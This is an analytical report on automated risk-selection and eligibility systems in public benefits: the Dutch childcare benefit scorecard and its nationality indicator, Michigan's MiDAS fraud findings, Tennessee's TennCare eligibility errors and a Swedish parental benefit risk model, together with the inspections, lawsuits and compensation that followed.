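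One of the strongest indicators was the parents' contribution, the part of the childcare bill that the benefit does not cover. Reviewers had found more mistakes in applications from parents who paid a small contribution. But the benefit covers a larger share of the bill for poorer families, so a small contribution is also a sign of a low income. A model that gives the contribution a large weight will tend to pick out poor families, whether or not anyone intended that.

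Training produced a scorecard, a table that lists the indicators and the points for each value. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, obtained eight scorecards, dated from March 2016 to April 2019, for its July 2020 investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model was easier to read than most models that learn from data, because anyone with the scorecard and an application could have seen which indicators had raised the score.

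### How staff numbers set the cut-off

Once a month, shortly before benefits went out, the department ran all its draft decisions through the model, which gave each one a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The department's reviewers then manually checked the highest-scoring drafts, as many as they could handle that month.

Suppose the model scores 100,000 draft decisions and the department has staff to review 500. The cut-off is then the 500th-highest score, so nobody has to decide how much risk justifies delaying a payment. The cut-off might be 0.7 one month and 0.3 in another, when people have filled in their forms more carefully, but reviewers would still get 500 files. If half the reviewers are on leave, the cut-off rises, and 250 families who would otherwise have had to wait get their money on time.

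If the scores were accurate probabilities, an average score of 0.05 would mean that about 5,000 drafts were faulty, ten times as many as the staff could check. With a cut-off of 0.3, about seven in ten of the families scoring just above it would have made no mistake.

Officials gave differing accounts of how applications were chosen for review. Staff told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that reviewers got the 100 highest-scoring childcare applications. The department had written to the National Ombudsman that, in principle, it checked everything above 0.8 and then added the next highest scores. The ministry wrote to parliament that fewer applications were selected when staff were short, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.8 would at least have been a decision about risk.

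Selection affected families before anyone opened their file. New applicants waited for their first payment, sometimes for several months. Existing recipients kept their old amount but did not get the increase they had asked for. The reviewer then compared the application with the legal conditions and, if something looked wrong, asked for documents. If the family did not send them, or the department failed to record them properly, the reviewer could cut a benefit that had been correct.

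Reviewers saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. This had an advantage, since a reviewer who sees a score of 0.95 may keep looking until they find a mistake. But reviewers also could not go straight to the doubtful point, explain to a parent why the department was asking, or tell the data specialists that an indicator kept producing false alarms. Van Huffelen herself concluded that future models would need better feedback between reviewers and data specialists.

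### Training on the model's own selections

The first training examples came mainly from applications that staff had checked before the model existed. Later the department added applications that the model had selected and reviewers had dealt with, along with some drawn at random. Each retraining changed the model's weights.

Retraining a model on the files it selected can correct an overestimate of a group's risk. Suppose Dutch and foreign parents both make mistakes in 5% of applications. Before the model existed, staff found 50 mistakes in routine checks of 1,000 Dutch parents' files. They checked only 200 foreign parents' files, all after tip-offs, and found 40 mistakes. The error rate in these examples is 5% for Dutch parents and 20% for foreign ones, so the model adds points for being foreign. Over the next few months, it sends reviewers many foreign parents' files with nothing wrong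 in them. These become examples of correct applications, and retraining on them reduces the points added for being foreign. This improves the model, but only after the department has held up hundreds of innocent people's payments.

The same process does little about mistakes that the model fails to detect. Suppose well-paid couples often misstate their childcare hours, but few of them appear in the old examples. The model gives them low scores, so nobody checks their files or adds new examples that would raise the scores, and the error can persist for as long as the model is in use.

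Random samples can reveal it, because every application has the same chance of being checked whatever its score. But random checks find fewer mistakes. The 500 applications with the highest scores might include 200 with mistakes, while 500 drawn at random from a pile with a 5% error rate would include about 25. A manager under pressure to show results will be reluctant to use reviewers' time that way. Van Huffelen did not say how many random cases the department used, so it is hard to judge how much of the problem they corrected. The tax office's models for tax returns seem to rely more heavily on random samples, according to *Risicoprofilering via nieuwe technologieën*, a position paper for parliament by Van der Linden, a lecturer at Tilburg University who also advises the tax office.

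Even a large random sample cannot fix wrong labels. When a reviewer cut a benefit because a document was missing, the application presumably went into the training data as incorrect, and the model gave higher scores to similar families. A randomly chosen family with a missing document would have received the same label.

### The Dutch citizenship indicator

One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Dual nationals counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Not being a citizen raised the score by an amount that depended on the other indicators. The department's director told the data protection authority that this indicator could not produce a high score alone.

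The Ministerie van Financiën gave two reasons for including nationality in the model. Around the time staff were developing it, there was a political uproar over a criminal group that had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands and claimed benefits in their names. Staff had also noticed that foreign applicants sometimes struggled with the application and made more mistakes. Those mistakes were at least as good a reason to make the form clearer as to give foreign applicants a higher risk score. The department later improved its website and added explanations in other languages, which the ministry thought might have helped foreign applicants meet the requirements.

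The deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. After hearing the department's explanation, the deputy concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The department could have checked for this every month by looking at whom the model selected, but it seems not to have done so properly until 2019.

Meanwhile the indicator lost weight, as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch citizenship. In October 2018 the department removed it from the childcare model because it no longer helped to predict mistakes. It still had slight predictive value in the rent model, but the department removed it there too after April 2019. Van Huffelen did not explain the timing. The data protection authority's inspectors had visited the department on 25 April.

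For five years, the indicator's place in the childcare model depended on whether it predicted mistakes. In July 2020, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the department was not allowed to use it. The authority accepted that nationality has some bearing on childcare benefit, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the indicator put a Belgian registered with a Dutch municipality, who could qualify, in the same category as somebody with no right to stay. The department could have used a less intrusive indicator that combined nationality with registration or a residence permit, so the authority found the use of nationality unnecessary and therefore unlawful. It also found the use of nationality discriminatory, because the department could not objectively justify the difference in treatment.

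Van der Linden argues that a statistical connection is not enough reason to treat people differently in enforcement, even if non-citizens did make more mistakes, at least at first, as a defender of the model might say. Two people who make the same mistake should have the same chance of being checked, but under this model the one without a Dutch passport had a higher chance.

Removing an indicator does not necessarily remove its effect. Van der Linden built an artificial example in which a model received each person's age in days and the number of days since they had registered with a municipality, but no information about origin. The two numbers are nearly equal for people born in the Netherlands, so a large gap between them identifies immigrants, and the model used that gap. To find such substitutes, an analyst has to train a second model to predict the forbidden characteristic from the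 other indicators, which requires data on that characteristic. The benefits department had the data to do this for citizenship, since it needed applicants' nationality to decide who qualified.

### What the evaluations missed and what outsiders could see

While the model was in use, the department evaluated whether the software worked, how reviewers handled the files and what the checks yielded. But it gave too little thought to the model's purpose and overall results, Van Huffelen wrote. Staff began examining these in 2018 and finished only in late 2019, when an advisory committee on the benefits system asked questions.

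The answers described the 1,000 highest childcare scores. People without Dutch nationality, single parents and city dwellers were overrepresented. So were families with an income below €20,000, several children in care, many hours of care or a long journey to it. The ministry thought demography partly explained this, because people on low incomes receive the highest benefits, but it could not rule out bias. It did not date the scores, so it is unclear whether the pattern continued after the citizenship indicator was removed.

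A model can do well on all the department's regular measures while selecting mostly poor single parents for review. Their benefits are large, so correcting them brings in a lot of money. To see whom the model picked, the department needed only a list of the top scores and the applicants' details, and it had both every month.

Outside inspectors had a harder time. The data protection authority received a tip about nationality in April 2017. That July the tax office assured it in writing that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks. The director of the benefits department corrected this statement in April 2019. The authority made four written demands for information and visited twice. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that the authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said at the presentation of the findings that the tax office had put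 the investigators on the wrong track several times.

Missing records also limited what the authority could prove. The tax office admitted that it had used the citizenship indicator since 2013, but it had no documentation of the model's training before March 2016, so the authority established the violation only from that month, leaving out about three years. Computable reported that the authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the processing of nationality.

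Parliament never received the model. Renske Leijten, an opposition member, asked for it in October 2021, after the department had stopped using it. Van Huffelen replied that it was an IT application, which nobody could turn into readable documents "at the press of a button" or hand over electronically. She sent more than 70 documents instead, mostly work instructions and descriptions of data sources, and offered a technical briefing. She could not guarantee that the set was complete, because most were operational papers that had never gone into a central archive.

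It may well have been difficult to hand over a working copy of the application, but in 2019 the department had given the data protection authority readable scorecards that showed the indicators and their points. Members of parliament could not have run test cases with a scorecard alone, because they would have needed the application and suitable data. No company owned the model and no trade secret prevented its disclosure, but the department had never prepared it for inspection by anyone else.

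### How much of the scandal the model caused

The biggest debts came from how the department interpreted the benefits legislation. If parents had not paid their whole contribution, or could not prove they had, the department reclaimed the entire benefit. For example, if a year of childcare cost €17,000 and the benefit covered €15,000, parents who paid only €1,500 of their €2,000 share would have to repay all €15,000. A proportional correction would be about €440. The Council of State, the highest administrative court in these cases, upheld this interpretation for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. A summary by the University of Antwerp puts the average amount reclaimed at €27,500–30,000.

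The legislation's all-or-nothing rule made the model far more dangerous. The department said it wanted to catch mistakes early, while repayments were still small, but a check that turned up one missing payment could ruin a family. Under a proportional rule, a family that the model picked out wrongly would mostly have suffered a delay.

Group fraud investigations, which did not depend on the model, were a second cause. From 2013 a special team looked for childcare agencies that organised fraud, and the department then treated their customers as suspects. In the best-known case it classed 317 clients of an Eindhoven childminding agency as fraudsters, although investigators had found no evidence of fraud there. Officials also searched by nationality, which required only a spreadsheet and a query form. In January 2014 they requested the records of every childcare applicant with Ghanaian nationality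 because of suspicions about one case. Their own analysis found no link between nationality and abuse and suggested that location was a more likely explanation. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged these searches discriminatory too.

No one knows how many parents were harmed because of the model. It was used only on provisional awards, before payment, and not in the final settlement after the end of the year. If reviewers got 100 childcare applications a month, the model would have selected about 8,000 in its six and a half years, though the number could be higher if the department usually had more reviewers. That estimate is well below the number of parents the government has since recognised as victims, and some of the parents selected would have lost nothing.

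Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the report that prompted Leijten's request, is the best-known account of the model. Amnesty called the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal and did not claim that it had caused the whole scandal. It argued that the use of citizenship amounted to racial profiling and revealed an assumption that people of certain nationalities were more likely to commit fraud. It also said that the model was a black box that changed itself without explicit programming, and that this obstructed accountability. Parents could not defend themselves because they could not find out why the department had selected them.

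The government accepted much of this. Van Huffelen agreed that the use of nationality had been discriminatory and called the results painful. But the government's account differs from Amnesty's. Amnesty wrote that the department suspended the benefits of parents whom the model selected, whereas the ministry said that existing recipients kept their old amount during the check. On race, the data protection authority supports the narrower claim, since it found discrimination by nationality but not enough evidence of racial discrimination. Amnesty could answer that nationality and ethnicity are closely connected in practice, and the features of the top 1,000 scores partly support that argument.

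Third, the model was a black box to reviewers and parents, as Amnesty said, but the data specialists could read its scorecards, and they decided when to retrain it and which examples to add. The department could have shown reviewers and parents the main reasons for a selection without changing the model. Amnesty recommended a ban on self-learning algorithms in government decisions with serious effects. Such a ban would have stopped this model, but a fixed scorecard containing the same citizenship indicator would have discriminated just as much, and without new examples the indicator's weight might never have fallen.

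Some later accounts give the software a larger role than the official documents support. According to the University of Antwerp's summary, parents with high scores lost their benefits without any assessment by an official, but the ministry and the data protection authority describe a manual review. This review was a poor safeguard, but it means people made the decisions to cut benefits, based on rules their superiors had set.

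### Compensation in 2026

Parents could apply to a recovery scheme for a full reassessment. By the end of 2025 the scheme had assessed all applications, more than 69,000 in total, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Every recognised victim gets at least €30,000. Answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, put the average payment at about €40,400 and the total paid by the end of 2025 at over €1.7 billion, which implies about 42,000 recognised parents. About 60% of them received only the minimum.

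Many parents lost more than that, for example because they had to sell their home, and can claim for additional damage. The Ministerie van Financiën (2026) had received over 20,000 such claims by 1 June and expected about 26,000. The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Clearing the queue for one of the original claim routes would have taken another ten to twenty years, so the ministry has been moving parents to faster routes that use standard amounts. On 3 June the Council of State concluded that the penalty payments the government owes for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive.

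The target was in doubt by autumn. A foundation that handles many of the claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Sandra Palmen, the state secretary now responsible, had warned in 2017, as a lawyer at the tax office, that the department was acting wrongly, but nothing changed. In an October letter, published by 1848.nl as *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), she announced measures to speed up the handling of objections and claims. The bill may also grow. In December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked parliamentary questions about a ruling by the district court in The Hague that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

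Poor records have also made the repair harder. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, as summarised in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The Ministerie van Financiën called the report incorrect and incomplete. The dispute is partly about parents who lost their benefit because they had supposedly not answered a letter. The department's postal records can show that it sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. Palmen refused to reopen the cases because this would mean reassessing every parent and would cause great distress.

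The criteria for compensation also omit selection by the model. To decide whether the department was biased against a parent, assessors ask, for instance, whether it stopped the benefit without an individual assessment, demanded too many documents or rejected a claim over the slightest irregularity. Amnesty had asked for compensation for parents whom the model selected partly because they were not Dutch.

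### The successor and the rules for risk selection

The department stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. Management shut it down for good in July 2020, after concluding that the model did not meet the requirements of European data protection law. The department had never properly described the privacy risks. It adopted the required impact assessment in March 2021, more than a year after it stopped using the model.

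Development of a successor began in 2020. The team decided not to reuse the old training examples and returned to fixed rules. Staff drew on experience to pick unusual patterns, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, which may mean that the applicant doesn't know which figure to enter. An application that matches at least one pattern can go to a reviewer, who knows the reason and explains it to the applicant. In September 2021 the department decided to test this approach on 500 applications for rent benefit, and it was still evaluating the pilot when Van Huffelen wrote to parliament in November. Fixed rules miss patterns that a model might discover in the data, but they let the department state the reason for every selection. They can affect some groups more than others, so the department would still need to check the results.

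Dutch agencies may still use risk models. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Lawyers disagreed about whether choosing a person for a check counts as such a decision, and in 2024 the government's own law firm thought it probably could count as one. That October, the data protection authority advised that agencies need no special legislation if any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. Agencies must also investigate the risk of discrimination, both beforehand and periodically afterwards, and make the selection clear enough to the people concerned.

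The old benefits model might have failed this test, because the delay in payment began when a file was selected, before any reviewer had looked at it. In 2020 the authority had treated the manual review as enough to keep the model outside the restriction on automated decisions.

It is uncertain how far agencies follow the advice. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, surveyed 86 public service organisations and held group discussions with eleven. Only 36 completed the questionnaire, so the results are indicative. All eleven checked their tools periodically in some way, though in some cases they checked only the technical operation. In general, the organisations had not explicitly considered the risk of discrimination when they developed and managed their tools. Some were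 still compiling a list of their tools.

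## When a vendor turns law into software: benefit systems in Michigan and Tennessee

In Australia and the Netherlands, public servants wrote the rules and had no supplier to share the blame with, but Michigan's unemployment agency had three suppliers. In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared unemployment claims with employers' records, accused people of fraud, fined them and collected the money. A later review overturned most of the accusations. The companies told a federal court that they had only built what the state asked for, and the state paid almost all the compensation.

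MiDAS followed fixed rules, set out in "logic trees" that specified which answers and events would lead to a finding of fraud. Judge David Lawson, who heard the case against the companies, called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in his December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

### Three companies and an agency

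The first vendor was CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy. It helped the state write the request for proposals, which told bidders what to build, and from early 2010 ran the office that kept the project on time and within budget. FAST Enterprises, a Colorado software company, signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its existing product, GenTAX. FAST agreed to configure almost all of MiDAS, develop the templates for its letters and train the staff. SAS Institute, a North Carolina company, signed in December 2012 to supply separate fraud-detection software that would pass its results to MiDAS, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions* of 2018.

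The agency wrote the logic trees, and FAST turned them into code. Clayton Tierney, who led the project for the agency, testified that the agency alone controlled the trees. On that evidence, the state had specification control even though a company did the programming.

The request for proposals called for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". If somebody did not answer a questionnaire, the system had to be able to decide the case on the information it already had. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of March 2021, Lawson found that the state had relied on CSG's expertise to write the request. So CSG had helped to shape the most harmful requirement before the state chose another company to build the system.

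To catch more fraud, CSG also advised the agency to average a person's earnings when the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, and to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. But it recommended safeguards too. MiDAS would only recommend a decision and an examiner would make it, though an examiner who disagreed with the recommendation would need a manager's approval. The questionnaire would state clearly that it concerned fraud and how much money was at stake. The agency adopted the averaging but not these safeguards. CSG's advice about examiners seems hard to reconcile with the request for proposals.

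### From a mismatched record to a fine

A case could begin when an employer's wage figures differed from a claimant's, or when an employer objected to a claim. MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. Its logic trees treated failure to reply in time as deliberate deception. They treated certain multiple-choice answers the same way, even if the person also indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS had no programming that could assess intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

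MiDAS usually recorded its decision at night and then issued two notices and a bill. The notices had the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, and the other accused the claimant, without explanation, of misleading the agency. The bill was for the overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days got a demand for payment with interest. The state then took their tax refunds and, if necessary, part of their wages.

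Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the case against the companies, stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Her former employer had told the agency that she left voluntarily. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. A year later it recorded a finding of fraud because she hadn't answered, and billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted deleting emails from the agency, which she no longer expected to need. The agency reversed the finding in 2017.

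Employers reported wages by the quarter, so MiDAS spread the total evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread a year's income over fortnights. Another plaintiff, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. The agency therefore claimed it had overpaid her $362 a week, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency, so her case is better evidence of how the calculation worked than of a false accusation.

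Staff who were involved in a case did not necessarily use their own judgement. In the MiDAS log, the word "batch" marked automated steps. In Kristen Mendyk's file, it appeared beside a series of decisions made within seconds of each other, late in the evening. An agency witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had decided her case. Michelle Davison's file had employees' names beside all but one of the relevant steps, but the employees used the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud because she had not returned a questionnaire. She said it had been sent to an old address. She won a late appeal in 2017.

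### What the 93% figure counted

The best-known statistic about MiDAS is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had reviewed 22,427 automated findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and overturned 20,965 of them. Lawson's 2018 opinion, summarising the plaintiffs' complaint, credits this review to Michigan's Auditor General, but according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016), the state's unemployment agency did it. The Auditor General's own statistic covered appeals, in which only 8% of the computer's fraud findings were affirmed.

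The 22,427 cases were only part of the total. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

| Group of fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Automated, final count (2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator (2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

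If the 40,195 cases include the first 22,427, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining automated findings. Across both groups in the final count, it reversed about 44,000 of 62,784, or 70%. The review left out another 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. These figures count cases, and some people had more than one.

A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. According to the Talent Investment Agency, most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Someone overpaid $1,000 by mistake would have to return $1,000, whereas a finding of fraud could raise the bill to $5,000.

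The state's explanation may make the overpayments sound more certain than they were. In May 2017, with about half of the staff-involved cases reviewed, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of reversals to averaging quarterly wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which the agency often struggled to get. It attributed only 5% of reversals to the absence of any overpayment, but without weekly wages it could not have known how much many of the other claimants owed. The 93% figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how often automated fraud accusations lacked support in the first group of cases, but not of how many people had claimed correctly.

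### Who checked the rules against the law

Michigan's statute at the time required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. Lawson thought MiDAS clearly was not a representative. Long-established case law also required the state to tell people what it accused them of and give them a reasonable chance to respond. A lawyer comparing the request for proposals with the statute could have spotted a problem before FAST wrote any code.

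Each party seems to have regarded this check as someone else's job. CSG's chief executive said that the state decided whether its policies and MiDAS complied with the law. FAST also argued that this was the agency's duty, although FAST had promised in writing that its product would comply with state and federal legislation. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, had not reviewed whether averaging was legal or personally checked whether certain forms were legally sufficient. The agency's legal department reviewed draft forms, but Susan Easton, whose team wrote them, could not recall whether anyone had discussed if the forms gave claimants due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the state takes their property.

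Geskey testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and had wanted findings to rest on substantial evidence. He said the agency ignored him. It isn't clear which of two successive directors received the advice.

Most of the fault lay in the state's instructions, which CSG had influenced. The later director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, said of MiDAS that "it did what we thought it was to do". FAST's translation of those instructions mattered less, though witnesses disagreed about whether its employees had helped word the questionnaires and notices. The plaintiffs alleged that some questionnaires were never sent, which would be a fault in the software or its operation. Old records also caused trouble. Government Technology reported that MiDAS decided cases dating back to 2007, and that CSG had warned in September 2014 that older cases were harder to handle, partly because staff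 had to work with converted data.

Ordinary testing would probably not have caught the worst problem. A tester checking the software against its specification would have passed it for treating an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. SAS's contract required it to test its own product against the user requirements, which has the same weakness. A better test would have been to run MiDAS on several hundred old cases that experienced examiners had already decided, and investigate why it found so much more fraud than they had. The agency could have done this without access to the source code.

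### What the agency could inspect and change

The agency had a good deal of control. It knew the logic trees because it had written them, and the log showed which steps were automatic. Moffett-Massey received progress reports every week or two and had to approve any change to the system. The state had an irrevocable licence for the software, so a dispute with a supplier would not have forced the state to stop using it. SAS had to repair defects in its product and take direction from the state's project managers.

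In August 2015, 22 months after MiDAS launched, Moffett-Massey had its automatic fraud decisions switched off. Staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, a federal Labor Department official warned her that an automated system could not make fraud determinations. She defended the method as lawful, replying that her staff had searched the rules and found no such restriction.

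After the launch, FAST's warranty required it to keep MiDAS doing "what it's expected to do". Such a warranty helps an agency when the software departs from its specification, but an unlawful rule that the programmers coded correctly is not that kind of defect. To change the rule, the agency would normally have to order the work and, unless the contract provided otherwise, pay for it.

The agency could once accuse thousands of people without evidence of intent, but later its software stopped it from pursuing some suspected fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that MiDAS could handle only certain kinds of fraud in claims under the CARES Act, the federal pandemic relief law. Nobody had programmed it to handle others, including some questions about eligibility for pandemic benefits. The agency had already announced plans to spend $78 million on a replacement,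 according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

Michigan still has problems overseeing its vendors. *IT Contracting* (2026), an audit of state technology contracts that the Michigan Office of the Auditor General published in April, lists insufficient oversight of vendor performance as its first finding. It also calls for controls on contracts to develop new systems.

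### Who was liable and who paid

The first important lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, sought changes to the system. In a settlement announced in February 2017, the agency agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review past findings. Michigan also passed legislation against fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer identified.

Cahoo and four others sued the three companies and several officials for damages in March 2017. The state's sovereign immunity would have made it difficult to seek damages from it in federal court. The officials could claim qualified immunity, which protects public employees from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Lawson refused CSG the same protection, reasoning that the company competed for business and could have bargained over liability or bought insurance. Because the state had hired contractors, claimants could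 sue some defendants who had less legal protection than the officials who instructed them.

FAST and CSG argued that the agency made all the decisions, but in March 2021 Lawson refused to dismiss the case against them on that ground. He considered CSG's influence substantial because CSG had recommended averaging and helped write the request for proposals. FAST had a better argument, since it may have had little control over policy, but its employees had attended development meetings and it had promised legal compliance. He also rejected FAST's defence that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith, because a contractor acting with the state could be liable if it had reason to question its orders.

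These rulings meant only that the claims could go to a jury. The court had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, and had dismissed the claim of one of the five, Hyon Pak. The other four settled with FAST and CSG for $180,000, an average of $45,000 each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawyers for both companies said their clients would clearly have won at trial. FAST's lawyers added that the plaintiffs had conceded that FAST was not responsible for any of the alleged harm. SAS was no longer a defendant by December 2020.

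The officials also escaped liability. Sutton (2023), writing for a federal appeals court, found that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that Moffett-Massey and Geskey violated clearly established law. Ferguson (2023) reported in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* that the judges were divided and sharply criticised the state's use of the system.

The larger payment came from *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action that claimants filed in 2015. The sides settled after seven years and two significant court decisions, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General (2022). Attorney General Dana Nessel spoke of people "falsely accused by their government" and called the settlement fair compensation. The legislature set aside $20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, as MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To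 UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reported.

Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of claimants in the settlement at about 3,000, which works out to an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. Their lawyer told Bridge Michigan that they would all recover more than 100% of their losses. The agency had originally estimated that MiDAS affected more than 40,000 people, so most received nothing from this settlement, though some had benefited from the earlier reviews. In August 2017 the state was already refunding more than $20.8 million.

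Excluding those refunds, the two damages settlements came to $20.18 million, of which the companies' settlement accounted for less than 1%. Michigan would have had a weak case for recovering some of its costs from its suppliers, because FAST could point to logic trees that the agency had written, and CSG could point to advice that the agency had only partly followed.

### Deloitte's Medicaid system in Tennessee

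In Tennessee, more of the trouble seems to have come from the software itself. TennCare is the state's version of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. It covers roughly 1.5 million people. In March 2019 it introduced the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System, which decides who qualifies. Deloitte and other contractors built the system for more than $400 million, according to Gizmodo. *Case Explainer* (Grusin and Edwards, 2024) reports that Deloitte also operates it. Grusin and Edwards work for the National Health Law Program, one of the organisations that sued TennCare over the system in 2020.

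On 26 August 2024, Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled against TennCare. He began his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, 2024) by writing that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get the healthcare they are entitled to. He found violations of the Medicaid Act, the Fourteenth Amendment and the Americans with Disabilities Act, according to StateScoop. TennCare's system often failed to load the right data, put people in the wrong households and made incorrect eligibility decisions. Thousands of people lost their coverage.

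The income limit depends on who belongs to the household, so an error about its members can easily leave a family without insurance. Suppose a mother of two earns $2,000 a month and the limit for three people is $2,500. The software wrongly adds her brother, who lives elsewhere and earns $1,800. It now counts the family's income as $3,800, and they lose their coverage even if the limit for four people is $3,000.

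Such errors suggest a failure to translate the rules or transfer the records properly, and testing too weak to detect it. In Michigan the software could follow its instructions perfectly and still produce an unlawful result, but no sensible specification would tell a system to ignore relevant data. TennCare had many existing members and could have tested the new system on their records before relying on it. Comparing the results with their previous eligibility would not have revealed every mistake, since some people's circumstances would have changed, but families suddenly gaining extra members should have stood out.

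Crenshaw found that TennCare itself had intentionally withheld information that families needed to get their coverage back (WKMS, 2024). Grusin and Edwards also describe faulty notices and barriers to the hearings that people were entitled to. The defendant was TennCare's director, Stephen Smith, not Deloitte, so the ruling did not divide the blame between the state and the company.

Crenshaw particularly criticized how long repairs took. In the passage quoted by WKMS, he said that TennCare "sat on its hands for months" before fixing system-wide errors that had wrongly ended disabled people's coverage. Schliep (2024) reports in *Tenn. Medicaid Program Illegally Cut Off Health Coverage* that he also called the agency "lethargic". TennCare could not turn off the faulty part, as Michigan had, because it needed the system to decide who should be insured. But it could have suspended terminations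 in the affected groups while programmers worked on repairs.

The contract can affect how quickly a repair starts. To change bought software, an agency commonly submits a change request. The vendor estimates the work, the two sides agree on a price and a date, and the vendor writes and tests the new code. The agency shouldn't have to negotiate a price for a defect covered by a warranty, so both sides have a financial reason to argue about whether a fault is a defect. In the example of the mother and her brother, the agency would say the extra household member resulted from a defect. The vendor might reply that the specification didn't cover how to treat a relative with an old address on file, and quote a price for the change. The family remains uninsured during the argument unless the agency restores their coverage by hand.

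TDMR's *Judge Rules Thousands Illegally Booted off Tennessee Medicaid by Deloitte System*, an article on a Texas advocacy site, treats the ruling as a warning about a similar system Deloitte designed for Texas. The Texas system may not have the same faults, since each state has its own eligibility rules, old records and software changes. But if two states do share faulty code, a repair in one will help the other only if Deloitte passes it on or the second state knows to ask.

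## Official secrecy and outside inspection: welfare agencies in the Nordic countries

An agency that builds its own system doesn't need a company's permission to show it to an inspector or a journalist, but it can still choose to keep the system secret. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, spent years refusing to describe a risk model that picked out parents for investigation, even though Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom-of-information laws. In 2018 an official inspectorate concluded that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected the conclusion and kept using the model until the summer of 2025.

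### How the agency came to use the model

The model covered a benefit for parents who stay home from work to look after a sick child. *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (Arnek and Lovén 2018), a report by two of the agency's own analysts, puts the benefit's cost at just over SEK 6 billion a year. In 2017 a computer made 61% of the four million decisions with no human involvement, by comparing applications with the agency's records. Those records could not show whether the parent had missed work or the child had missed preschool. From 2008 to 2012 parents had to send a certificate signed by the preschool or school. The government abolished this requirement after complaints about paperwork and expected the agency to compensate with better checks.

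The agency originally discussed both checking about 5% of applications at random and developing a risk model. It tested the model in 2013 and 2014, then made it part of its regular checks. Because the model found mistakes more often than random selection did, the agency cut random checks from 93,150 applications in 2013 to 1,065 in 2017.

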